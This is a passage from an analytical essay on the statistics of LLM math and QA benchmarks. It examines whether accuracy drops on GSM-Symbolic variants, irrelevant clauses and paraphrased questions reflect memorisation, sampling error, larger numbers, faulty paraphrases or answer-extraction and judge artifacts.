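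The scores on the original questions are also uncertain, because there are only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88 correct answers give a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the variants. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found no significant difference for 21. Three did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1), and one did significantly better (Llama 3 8B).

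Two of those four results involve the duplicated figures. The 2024 table lists a 24.4-point loss for Gemma 7B and a 13.6-point gain for Llama 3 8B. In the 2026 re-evaluation described below, Gemma 7B lost 0.3 points and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6.

The tests were also weak, because Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual questions and had to treat the originals and the variants as unrelated sets. They then looked for a general trend across seven models, one from each family, so that they wouldn't count related models as separate evidence. The trend was just significant with the largest model from each family (p = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (p = 0.078). They concluded that there was weak evidence of a general decline.

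### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the variants were harder. For the one template that the 2024 paper printed in full, the original problem has 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. The template draws a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it cannot generate the original question.

To see how much this might matter, they gave Phi-3.5-mini simple additions and estimated how its accuracy depended on the number of digits. They then calculated its chance of getting all three operations in the toy problem right. With the template's ranges, the result was

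0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 82.1%

With smaller ranges that included the original values, accuracy was 86.6%. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on the variants in the 2024 study. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same calculation gave only 0.8 points.

This shows that arithmetic errors could produce a drop of the right size in a model that sets up every problem correctly. But it covers a single template, and bare additions may not reflect how accurately a model calculates in the middle of a written solution. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked calculations in written solutions more directly for a different model, the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B. They found that 98.9% of the equations in its solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution contains four equations, those rates imply about 2 points of extra errors on the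 variants, but this model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points in the 2024 table. So arithmetic errors probably explain some of the drop, and their share may differ a lot between models.

### The authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to the blog post in a revised version of their paper. They reported a test in which the differences were significant for all the models they examined except Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They also accepted that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

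The two sides disagree mainly about whether the score on the original questions has any sampling error. GSM-Symbolic treats that score as a fixed number and compares it with the average over the 50 sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of that average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.48 points, so the original score is 12 standard errors away. But if the original questions are just one more set from the same templates, their score should vary as much as the other sets' scores do. The original score of 88.0% is then only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is not a significant difference. Phi-2's original score is about 3.2 standard deviations above its average, so the difference would be significant either way.

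The original score can be treated as fixed when claiming only that a model did better on these 100 questions than it usually does on their variants. But this doesn't show that the model did better *because* the questions were public, since any particular set of numbers might happen to be a little easier than average.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also defended a different view of reasoning, comparing an ideal reasoner to a student who solves every grade-school question and fails every high-school question. Such a student might score 50% on a mixed test, but changing the names in the questions should never change the result. They found that Gemma 2 9B did not behave like this, even on variants with new names and the original numbers, so larger numbers can't explain the finding. This is a fair point about reliability, but it is not evidence of memorisation, because occasional slips would produce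 the same pattern. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that people make such slips too, but believed that they are extremely rare on questions this simple.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

The blog post could only use published averages. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, in its latest version from 2026, reports a new run of 20 of the open models on the same questions with the same prompt. With a result for every question, its authors could fit a mixed-effects logistic regression for each model:

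log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × variant + u

- β₀ is the log-odds of solving an original question of average difficulty.
- "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so β₁ is the change in log-odds that comes with being a variant. Raising e to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, and a ratio below 1 means that the model does worse on variants.
- u is the "random effect". It has a different value for each template, which allows some templates to be easier than others and takes account of the fact that an original question and its 50 variants belong together.

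An odds ratio of 0.5 halves the odds of a correct answer. If a model solves the original question 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), it will solve the variants 67% of the time (2 to 1). If it solves the original 99% of the time, it will solve the variants 98% of the time. Many templates are very easy or very hard for a given model, so even an odds ratio well below 1 can mean only a modest drop in average accuracy.

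To measure the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement, fitted the regression again, and repeated this 2,000 times. (An earlier version of the analysis relied on a single fit per model, and it found two more significant results.) They then added a measure of number size to the regression, to see whether larger numbers could explain the drops. For the eight models with a significant drop, the results were as follows:

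| Model | Original questions | Variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio allowing for number size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
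| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-following | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

Even these eight results need some caution, because 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false positive on average when there are no real differences. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. After this correction, only Phi-2's drop remains significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies such corrections across every comparison, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

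The other 12 models may also have had a real drop. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average loss was 5.3 points. Llama 3 8B's loss of 7.6 points was significant, while its instruction-following version's loss of 7.1 points was not. For Phi-3-medium, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.13 to 1.56, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large drop to a gain. The study didn't run equivalence tests.

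A study with only one answer to each of 100 original questions can rarely show whether a change in wording affects a single model's accuracy. But the multilingual study by Enevoldsen and colleagues, which pooled many models and languages, found a clear average loss in accuracy.

Even if most models lose accuracy, contamination may not be the cause. All the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions are slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model will do worse on the variants.

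### Number size as an explanation

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* confirms that the numbers in the variants are larger than those in the originals. Where the two cumulative distributions differ most, the share of numbers below a given size is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly.

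The regression measures number size as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a question. The sum is 2.4 for Nadia's problem, which has 14 pencils and 3 boxes of 6, and would be 4.0 with 47 pencils and 13 boxes of 16. Larger sums were associated with significantly lower accuracy in four of the eight models.

Allowing for number size made the drop nonsignificant in four of the eight models, and the paper concludes that larger numbers account for significance in half of the cases. This is true, but a drop can lose significance without shrinking much. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, which removes about half of the effect in log-odds. Gemma 2B's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of its estimated drop remains, and the result lost significance because it was borderline to begin with. In Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B, allowing for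 number size made almost no difference.

### Different models, different failures

The researchers also ran the eight models with four other prompts. One reworded the solved examples, and another arranged them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a short program, which an interpreter ran so that the model didn't have to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of these prompts.

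With the headings, Phi-2 still did much worse on the variants (63.0% to 46.0%), but when it wrote programs, its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.6% with the simpler of the two program prompts. This suggests its main problem was arithmetic. With the original prompt, it also left many questions unanswered, which may have added to its 20-point drop.

Gemma 2B showed a drop with the reworded examples but not with the headings, perhaps because writing out the given quantities helped it keep track of what each number referred to. The evidence is thin, since the model solved only 12 of the 100 original questions with the headings. Llama 3 8B had trouble with the new formats themselves. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% when the examples were reworded, and it often gave an empty answer.

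Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral are the best candidates for memorisation because their drops were significant only with the original prompt and number size didn't explain them. The paper attributes these drops to patterns learned from the training data, but acknowledges that extreme sensitivity to formatting could also explain them. Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points with the reworded examples (odds ratio 0.50, p = 0.11).

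These explanations are hypotheses based on the models' answers, and the paper presents them that way. Its measure of number size does not account for fractions or the difficulty of particular operations. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and were already old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current leading models.

### The irrelevant clauses

Sampling error can't explain the accuracy drops from irrelevant clauses, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant for all 25 models. It's unclear, though, whether the clauses were really irrelevant. Someone who reads that five kiwis were smaller than average may reasonably wonder why the question mentions it and decide that those five shouldn't count.

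A rerun in March 2026 tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant-clause questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 of the variants, 945 of which were usable. On the full set, the drops were very similar to those in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was irrelevant, and kept only the 117 questions whose clauses passed. One clause that passed offered a discount on orders of 50 or more, in a problem about a smaller order. One that failed gave last month's sale price for an item, which a reader might take as the price to use. On the 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

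A sample of 117 is small enough that a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed. If 5% of the answers changed, the 95% interval would extend about 4 points on either side of the result. The sample is still large enough to detect a drop of 30 points, which is roughly what GPT-4o had lost in 2024.

The filtering is a bigger concern. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection. But both judges are language models, and a clause that leads one model to use a number may well be classified as relevant by another. The filter may therefore have removed the most distracting clauses along with the ambiguous ones.

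Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math Reasoning*, rebuilt the test in a different way and found that large drops remained in three older open models. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one by hand that didn't affect the answer but was plausible enough to distract. They also wrote harmless filler clauses as a control, some of which contained the same numbers as the distracting ones. Llama 3.3 70B, working step by step, gave these results:

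| Added clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Filler without a number | 94.1% |
| Filler with the same number | 89.8% |
| Distracting clause | 78.0% |

The extra length made almost no difference to accuracy. An extra number lowered it by about 4 points, and the meaning of the distracting clause lowered it by another 12. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell much further, from 85.9% to 55.6%.

Qu and Gomes traced the failures to the part of the model's computation that selects which operations to perform. When they doubled the output of 134 attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) in that part, Llama 3.3 70B corrected 51% of its wrong answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere. This suggests that the model forms a wrong plan rather than recalling a stored answer, but it doesn't show whether the plan was a reasoning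 error or a defensible reading of an odd question.

The clauses in the two rebuilt tests were selected in nearly opposite ways. The March rerun kept clauses that a model classified as clearly irrelevant, while Qu and Gomes chose clauses that were hard to ignore. The two tests also used different models, so their results don't contradict each other. A good way to settle the issue would be to give the questions to people and keep the clauses that people ignore but models do not.

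## Experiments that paraphrase benchmark questions

Three studies paraphrased benchmark questions and left any answer options unchanged. All three used language models to write the paraphrases but differed a lot in how carefully they checked them.

| | Lunardi and colleagues | Navarro Carranza | Faghih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Models | 34 | 2, with about 7 billion parameters each | 13 |
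| Questions | About 53,000 from six multiple-choice benchmarks | 599 from the two parts of ARC, a set of school science questions | About 2,800 from four benchmarks with open answers |
| Paraphrases | Five per question, by GPT-4o mini | One per question, by whichever of the two models wasn't answering | Several per question (about eight on GSM8K), by GPT-4.1 mini |
| Check on meaning | Indirect, by comparing the models' answers | Automatic checks of length and form | Automatic checks of meaning, plus human judgements on about 1,250 pairs |
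| Result | Most models scored lower | Drops of 6 to 10 points | Average accuracy mostly within 5 points of the original |

### How far scores fall

Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark by randomly picking either the original wording or one of its paraphrases for each question. They then compared each model's score on the original benchmark with the middle half of its scores on the mixed versions. On MMLU, the original score was above this range for 28 models, within it for 5 and below it for 1.

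If the original wording were no different from the others, its score would land above the range about a quarter of the time, or for 8 or 9 of the 34 models. It did so for 28, which is a clear excess even allowing for the models all having answered the same questions.

The drops may be tiny, though, because MMLU has so many questions that the range is very narrow. If a fifth of the questions get mixed results across the wordings, the range extends only about 0.1 points either side of its middle, so a model that lost a quarter of a point would count as having fallen. Across all models, accuracy averaged 54% on the first paraphrase. On the original wordings, it averaged about 59% if each benchmark counts equally and 55% if each question does, so the typical drop was probably between 1 and 5 points.

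The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. A value of 0.9 means that 95% of the pairs of models kept their order. This isn't very surprising, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, and drops of a few points can't change the order of many models when their scores are so spread out.

Lunardi and colleagues sensibly left the five lowest-ranked models out of their robustness plots because of low accuracy. Four of the five had the same scores, to the percentage point, on all six benchmarks, as they would if they all chose the same option number for every question. Including models whose accuracy has little room to fall would make models in general look more robust.

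Such models would also look perfectly consistent. This probably explains why, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers (a correlation of −0.51), which puzzled the researchers. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (a correlation of 0.79).

The MMLU counts add up to 34, however, so they seem to include the five models missing from the plot. A model that always picks the same option would automatically fall within the range, so those five may be the ones that "stayed within it", while all the others moved outside it.

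Navarro Carranza found larger drops. On 300 questions from the easier part of ARC, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral 7B from 84% to 74%. On 299 questions from the harder part, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 89% to 83% and Mistral 7B from 75% to 69%.

A 6-point drop on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers. That loss would be significant under McNemar's test unless more than about a quarter of the questions had changed between right and wrong, which would be a lot for a simple rewording. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of each drop is uncertain. For example, if a model lost 33 items and gained 15, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The sample is too small to support the paper's suggestion that Mistral was more fragile on the easier questions.

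### Why the original wording might score higher

In the study of 34 models, the first and last paraphrases had the same average accuracy, 54%. Lunardi and colleagues took this as evidence that the paraphrases were equivalent in meaning. But the original wording averaged higher, when it should also have averaged 54% if all six wordings were interchangeable. The models may have memorised the original questions, but there are other possible explanations.

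GPT-4o mini wrote all five paraphrases directly from the original. If it spoiled 5% of the questions each time, accuracy would be the same on the first and last paraphrases, but lower than on the original. Equal accuracy across the paraphrases therefore shows only that they were about equally good.

The instructions to GPT-4o mini probably led it to damage some questions. They required it to avoid negations, which is awkward for a question asking which option is *not* true. They also required it to complete sentence fragments in a natural way. HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, asks which of four endings best continues a short passage. If the passage stops mid-sentence and the paraphrase finishes the sentence, perhaps none of the endings will fit.

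The researchers also pointed out that as they added paraphrases of a question, models gave more distinct answers. Adding paraphrases could not lower that number, and a paraphrase with the wrong meaning would also raise it.

The paper's evidence for contamination is weak. Older benchmarks tended to have more models that did worse on the paraphrases, but the correlation with release date was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be statistically significant. The newest of the six, MMLU, came out in 2020, so all of them had been public for years before most of these models existed.

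Navarro Carranza's checks required a paraphrase to differ from the original and to be at least 60% as long, so a paraphrase that dropped an essential condition could pass. Manual inspection did find paraphrases that added or omitted information. If such changes left a model guessing among four options, spoiling 9% of the questions this way would be enough to lower Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 90% to 84%. Mistral's 10-point drop would require spoiling 17%. When three attempts at a paraphrase failed the checks, the original wording stayed in the test, which would make the drop look smaller.

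Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases much more carefully. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original question. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether the paraphrase and the original asked for exactly the same information, and a second program to test whether each implied the other. Human annotators agreed with this procedure on 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the benchmark.

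The remaining errors may still matter on GSM8K, where agreement was lowest, at 92.4%. Average accuracy across the wordings dropped there for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If most of the disagreements were over paraphrases that had passed the checks but changed the problem, those paraphrases could account for most of this drop.

A stricter version of the procedure, which also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, raised agreement to about 98%. The researchers then remeasured how often the majority result across a question's wordings differed from the original result. This share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore explain much of the apparent instability of the strongest models, but very little of it in weaker ones.

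### How lost and gained items cancel

Readers can use the percentages published by Faghih and colleagues to calculate how many questions each model lost and gained. A question counts as lost if the model got the original right but most of the wordings wrong, and as gained if the reverse happened.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 385 | 22 | 22 | 0.0 points |
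| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 970 | 28 | 27 | −0.1 points |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 970 | 17 | 13 | −0.4 points |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 929 | 52 | 66 | +1.5 points |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 870 | 74 | 45 | −3.3 points |

GPT-3.5 changed on almost exactly as many questions as Llama 3 8B (118 and 119), yet its score rose and Llama's fell.

The paper reports that Qwen3 1.7B's original result differed from the majority result on 89 questions (23%) in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Only 44 of these changed between right and wrong. On the other 45, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

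Accuracy can also fall because a model declines to answer more often, which can be mistaken for lost knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 9.1% correct on the original wordings to 7.1% on average across the paraphrases, while the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 54% to 65%. When it attempted an answer, it was right about 20% of the time in both cases, so paraphrasing seems to have made it more likely to decline without making its answers less reliable.

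### Instability that resembles contamination

Faghih and colleagues conclude from this two-way movement that memorisation can't be the only explanation for benchmark performance, and that some apparent signs of contamination may instead reflect sensitivity to wording. Memorising the original wording would explain why a model gets some questions wrong once they are paraphrased, but not why it fails on other questions in their original wording and then answers the paraphrases correctly.

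If the original and paraphrased wordings are interchangeable, a model's answers should change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. The number of questions it gets right only after paraphrasing is therefore a rough estimate of how many it would get wrong only after paraphrasing without any memorisation.

A model may be contaminated even if it answers some questions correctly only after they are paraphrased. If it had memorised some questions and was unstable on the rest, it would lose some correct answers and gain others when the wording changed. Clearer paraphrases could even produce enough gains to cancel the loss of memorised answers.

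The majority vote can also hide losses. If a model answers two of a question's nine wordings incorrectly, the majority answer is still correct. This is why GPT-4.1's majority score on GSM8K fell by only 0.4 points while its average accuracy fell by 4.3.

### Right on every wording, or on at least one

A single accuracy figure can't separate a model that always solves 80% of the questions from one that solves every question 80% of the time. Faghih and colleagues therefore report four scores:

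- accuracy on the original wording
- average accuracy over the wordings
- the share of questions that the model gets right on all wordings
- the share that it gets right on at least one

On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording and 89.7% on average, but it was right on all wordings for only 70.0% of the questions, a figure the paper calls "reliable capability". This measure is very sensitive to faulty paraphrases, because one is enough to fail a question. If 4% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults were scattered at random, a perfect model facing eight paraphrases per question would score 72%.

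The researchers use the share of questions a model answers correctly on at least one wording as a measure of "latent" knowledge, which the model has but can't always retrieve. For some models, this share was about 30 points above the original accuracy. The researchers argue that lucky guesses are rare on open questions, since a model could name thousands of cities as the capital of France. But a model may have narrowed down the possible answers without knowing the right one. Suppose that, for each wording of a question about Mary Shelley's birth year, a model is equally likely to answer 1795, 1797 or 1799. Over nine wordings, it has a 97% chance of giving the correct year, 1797, at least once.

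Both scores also depend on the number of paraphrases. Adding more can only lower the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording and can only raise the share it answers correctly in at least one, so scores from studies with different numbers of paraphrases aren't directly comparable.

The researchers tried to recover latent knowledge by having models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but most of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct and from 39.5% to 68.2% wrong, so the main change was that it attempted more questions. GPT-4.1 is a better example of recovered knowledge, because it gained 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong answers.

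### Strict scores near the ceiling

A strict score can reveal differences between models that are all close to 100%. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four. For one question, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On a stricter score called family pass⁴, they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

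To pass a family, a model must solve all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Some drop in the score is therefore inevitable. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and makes its errors independently. With one attempt at each variant, it would pass about 89% of families (0.97⁴). With four attempts at each, it would need 16 correct answers and would pass only about 61% (0.97¹⁶).

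Neither calculation includes any effect of wording, so the gap between 97% and 86% is not evidence that the models are sensitive to wording. If each variant did get four attempts, 86% is much better than independent errors would give, which would mean that the errors were concentrated in a few families that the models failed repeatedly. Researchers could test whether the variants matter by comparing the family score with the score for 16 attempts at a single variant.

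*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout. They therefore aren't pure paraphrases either, and some are closer to template variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The questions are also unusually difficult for models, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

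### How to validate a paraphrase

The simplest way to check a paraphrase is to ask people whether it asks exactly the same thing as the original, as Faghih and colleagues did. But a reader who sees both versions may fill in a missing detail from the original without noticing. In a stricter check, one person reads only the paraphrase and writes down the quantities, the conditions and what the question asks for, and another compares these notes with the original. For multiple-choice questions, the first person should also see the options, because a paraphrase can keep the question's meaning but no longer fit the options.

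A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a question and still be harder to understand. To test for this, researchers can have people answer the questions, randomly giving half of them the original and half the paraphrase. If the same people answered both, they would remember the first version. If accuracy falls as much for people as for the model, the paraphrase is probably just harder. Detecting a fall in human accuracy from 90% to 87% would require roughly 1,800 answers to each version, even if every answer were independent.

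A fairer sample for checking paraphrases includes questions the model got right only before rewording, questions it got right only after, and questions where the result didn't change. The people checking them shouldn't know which group a question belongs to. Checking only the first group would cost less, but it would find the faulty paraphrases that lowered the score and miss those that raised it by hinting at the answer.

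Matching the length and vocabulary of the original and paraphrased questions helps to keep their difficulty equal, but it is better to measure the effect of rewording directly. Researchers can do this by applying the same paraphrasing procedure to new questions written after the model's training ended. The model can't have memorised their wording, so any drop in accuracy on the paraphrased versions estimates the effect of the rewording itself. If the drop on the public benchmark is no larger, memorisation explains little of it.

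An easier alternative is to paraphrase the already paraphrased questions again. A model that relied on the exact original wording should lose most of that advantage in the first round. Errors from careless paraphrasing would keep accumulating, so a second accuracy drop of similar size would suggest that the paraphraser is causing the drops.

### Results from older models

Most of the models in the three paraphrase studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes how Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months of publication. Turner mentions that made-up references have almost vanished in the leading models, but gives no example about question wording. The retest is a reason to expect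 smaller accuracy drops from paraphrasing in current models, but it can't be used to estimate how much smaller.

Accuracy drops also shrink when scores are near the maximum, so a retest on an old, easy benchmark could find almost no drop even if models were as sensitive to wording as before.

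## How the answer format creates or hides a drop

To score a model, a program first has to find the answer in each reply. This step, called answer extraction, may depend on the form of an answer as well as its content. Rewording a question often changes how a model phrases its reply, so the score can fall even when the answers stay the same. Multiple-choice options can hide a real loss, because models can answer some questions from the options alone.

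### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose the question about Mary Shelley's year of birth comes with four options: (A) 1775, (B) 1797, (C) 1812 and (D) 1819.

One scoring method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and picks whichever of the four option letters has the highest. This works well if the model was about to write a letter. If a new prompt makes it likely to begin with "Mary Shelley was born in", the four letters may share only 1% of the probability, and the top letter may reflect a bias towards A rather than the answer the model was about to give.

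Another method compares the probabilities of the option texts. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in "1797", does the same for the other years, and picks the option with the highest product. The question's wording affects these probabilities because each option is scored as a continuation of it. "1797" follows naturally from "Mary Shelley was born in", but after a full question, "She" or "In" might be a more likely start. This affects all the options about equally when they are all years, but it can change which one scores highest when they differ in length or grammar.

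In pattern matching, the model writes freely and a program then searches the reply for a phrase such as "Answer: B". A program that looks only for a letter will miss an answer written as "She was born in 1797".

The last method gives the question, the correct answer and the reply to a second language model, which acts as a judge. The judge can accept "B", "1797" or "the second option", but it also makes errors. If one wording leads the model to reply "1797" and another leads it to reply "the late 1790s", the judge may accept only "1797".

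### How unreadable answers produce a drop

Suppose a model answers 500 questions in two wordings and gives the same answers both times, 400 of them right. The scoring program extracts every answer to the original questions, but 20 answers (4%) to the reworded ones don't match its pattern, so it marks them wrong. If 16 of those 20 were correct, the same rate as the rest, the score falls from 80.0% to 76.8%.

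McNemar's test gives the same p-value whether the program or the model failed. Here the model seems to have lost 16 items and gained none, so the p-value is about 0.003% and the drop would look very convincing.

Leaving out the 20 unreadable answers gives the correct score here, since 384 of the other 480 are right, or 80%. But if all 20 had been wrong and the full score were still 80%, leaving them out would have raised it to 83.3%. Researchers who can't inspect the unreadable answers can report both extremes, which are 76.8% if none of the 20 were right and 80.8% if all were. For example, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports an additional error rate that counts every unreadable verdict as an error, because its program couldn't read 30 of 210 responses, including every response to two of the questions.

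It is better to report four kinds of failure separately:

| Outcome | Example | What an increase after rewording suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "(C) 1812" | Lost knowledge, a harder question or a faulty paraphrase |
| Unreadable | "The second option" | A change in the form of the replies |
| Empty | No final answer | A length limit, or trouble with the new prompt |
| Refused | "I can't say for certain" | A greater tendency to decline |

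The last two have already come up. Llama 3 8B gave empty answers to reworded GSM-Symbolic prompts, and GPT-3.5 tended to decline paraphrased factual questions.

*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) is a good model for reporting. Its program searches multiple-choice replies for six patterns and sends any reply that matches none to a judge. Each result records whether the reply was scored by pattern, scored by a judge, or left unscored, so readers can still calculate the strict score.

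### A scorer that failed on one prompt

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models with five variants of each prompt. For multiple-choice questions, their program read only the first character of the reply. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, their five main models averaged 79.6% over four of the variants. The fifth variant asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the average fell to 14.2%, well below the chance level of 25%.

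Replies to the fifth variant often began with a word such as "The" or "Let", and the program marked those replies wrong. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", average accuracy rose to 75.5%. They also tried adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and making the model produce one letter, which gave 80.8%.

The choice of repair also mattered. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 89.7% on the first four variants. On the fifth, it scored 89.6% with the forced letter but 71.0% with the phrase search, so the phrase search alone would still have left an apparent drop of almost 19 points. The phrase search scored lower because some replies repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

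A paraphrase can also make replies unreadable. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked the models to state their confidence as a number. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five datasets. With three other prompts, it did so at least 80% of the time in 12 of the 15 combinations of prompt and dataset. An average over all the prompts would have hidden this failure. It affected stated confidence rather than answers, but answers could become unreadable in the same way.

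### Replacing rigid scoring with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work comes from rigid scoring, which compared option probabilities on multiple-choice benchmarks and used pattern matching on open-ended ones. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, written with help from GPT-4o. The templates varied the instructions, option labels and requested answer format, but not the questions. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

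On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, which is impossible for 12 scores with that standard deviation, so it probably means 1.7.)

The ranking of the models also became more stable. This table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means an identical ranking:

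| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The rigid scoring for MATH treated mathematically equal expressions as the same answer, and its results were as stable as the judge's, so good pattern matching can be enough. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the rigid method used probabilities while the judge scored written replies, so the comparison changed both the answer format and the scoring method. Most of the gain in stability may have come from letting the models write out their answers.

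The study's human check also provides evidence of real sensitivity. Annotators graded one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was always right or always wrong on 73% of the questions across the six benchmarks, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on correctness. This is fair for average scores, but many individual results changed, as they did in the paraphrase studies. Since the templates did not change the questions, the experiment can't show that drops on paraphrased questions come from scoring.

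### How stable the judges are

If a judge replaces rigid scoring, its sensitivity to wording starts to matter. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured that sensitivity with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge received each item under two wordings of its instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Repeats of identical prompts served as the baseline.

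Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points for judgements of factual accuracy and by 18.1 points for ratings of a summary's coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Much of the larger drop came from the scale, since grouping the ratings into high and low reduced it to 7.4 points.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert et al., 2026) included a task closer to benchmark scoring, in which LLM judges compared answers with a reference answer and rated them from 1 to 5. Agreement (kappa) across five wordings of the instruction averaged 0.47. Over all the paper's tasks, agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.80 for people who received varied instructions. The judges ranged from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120b.

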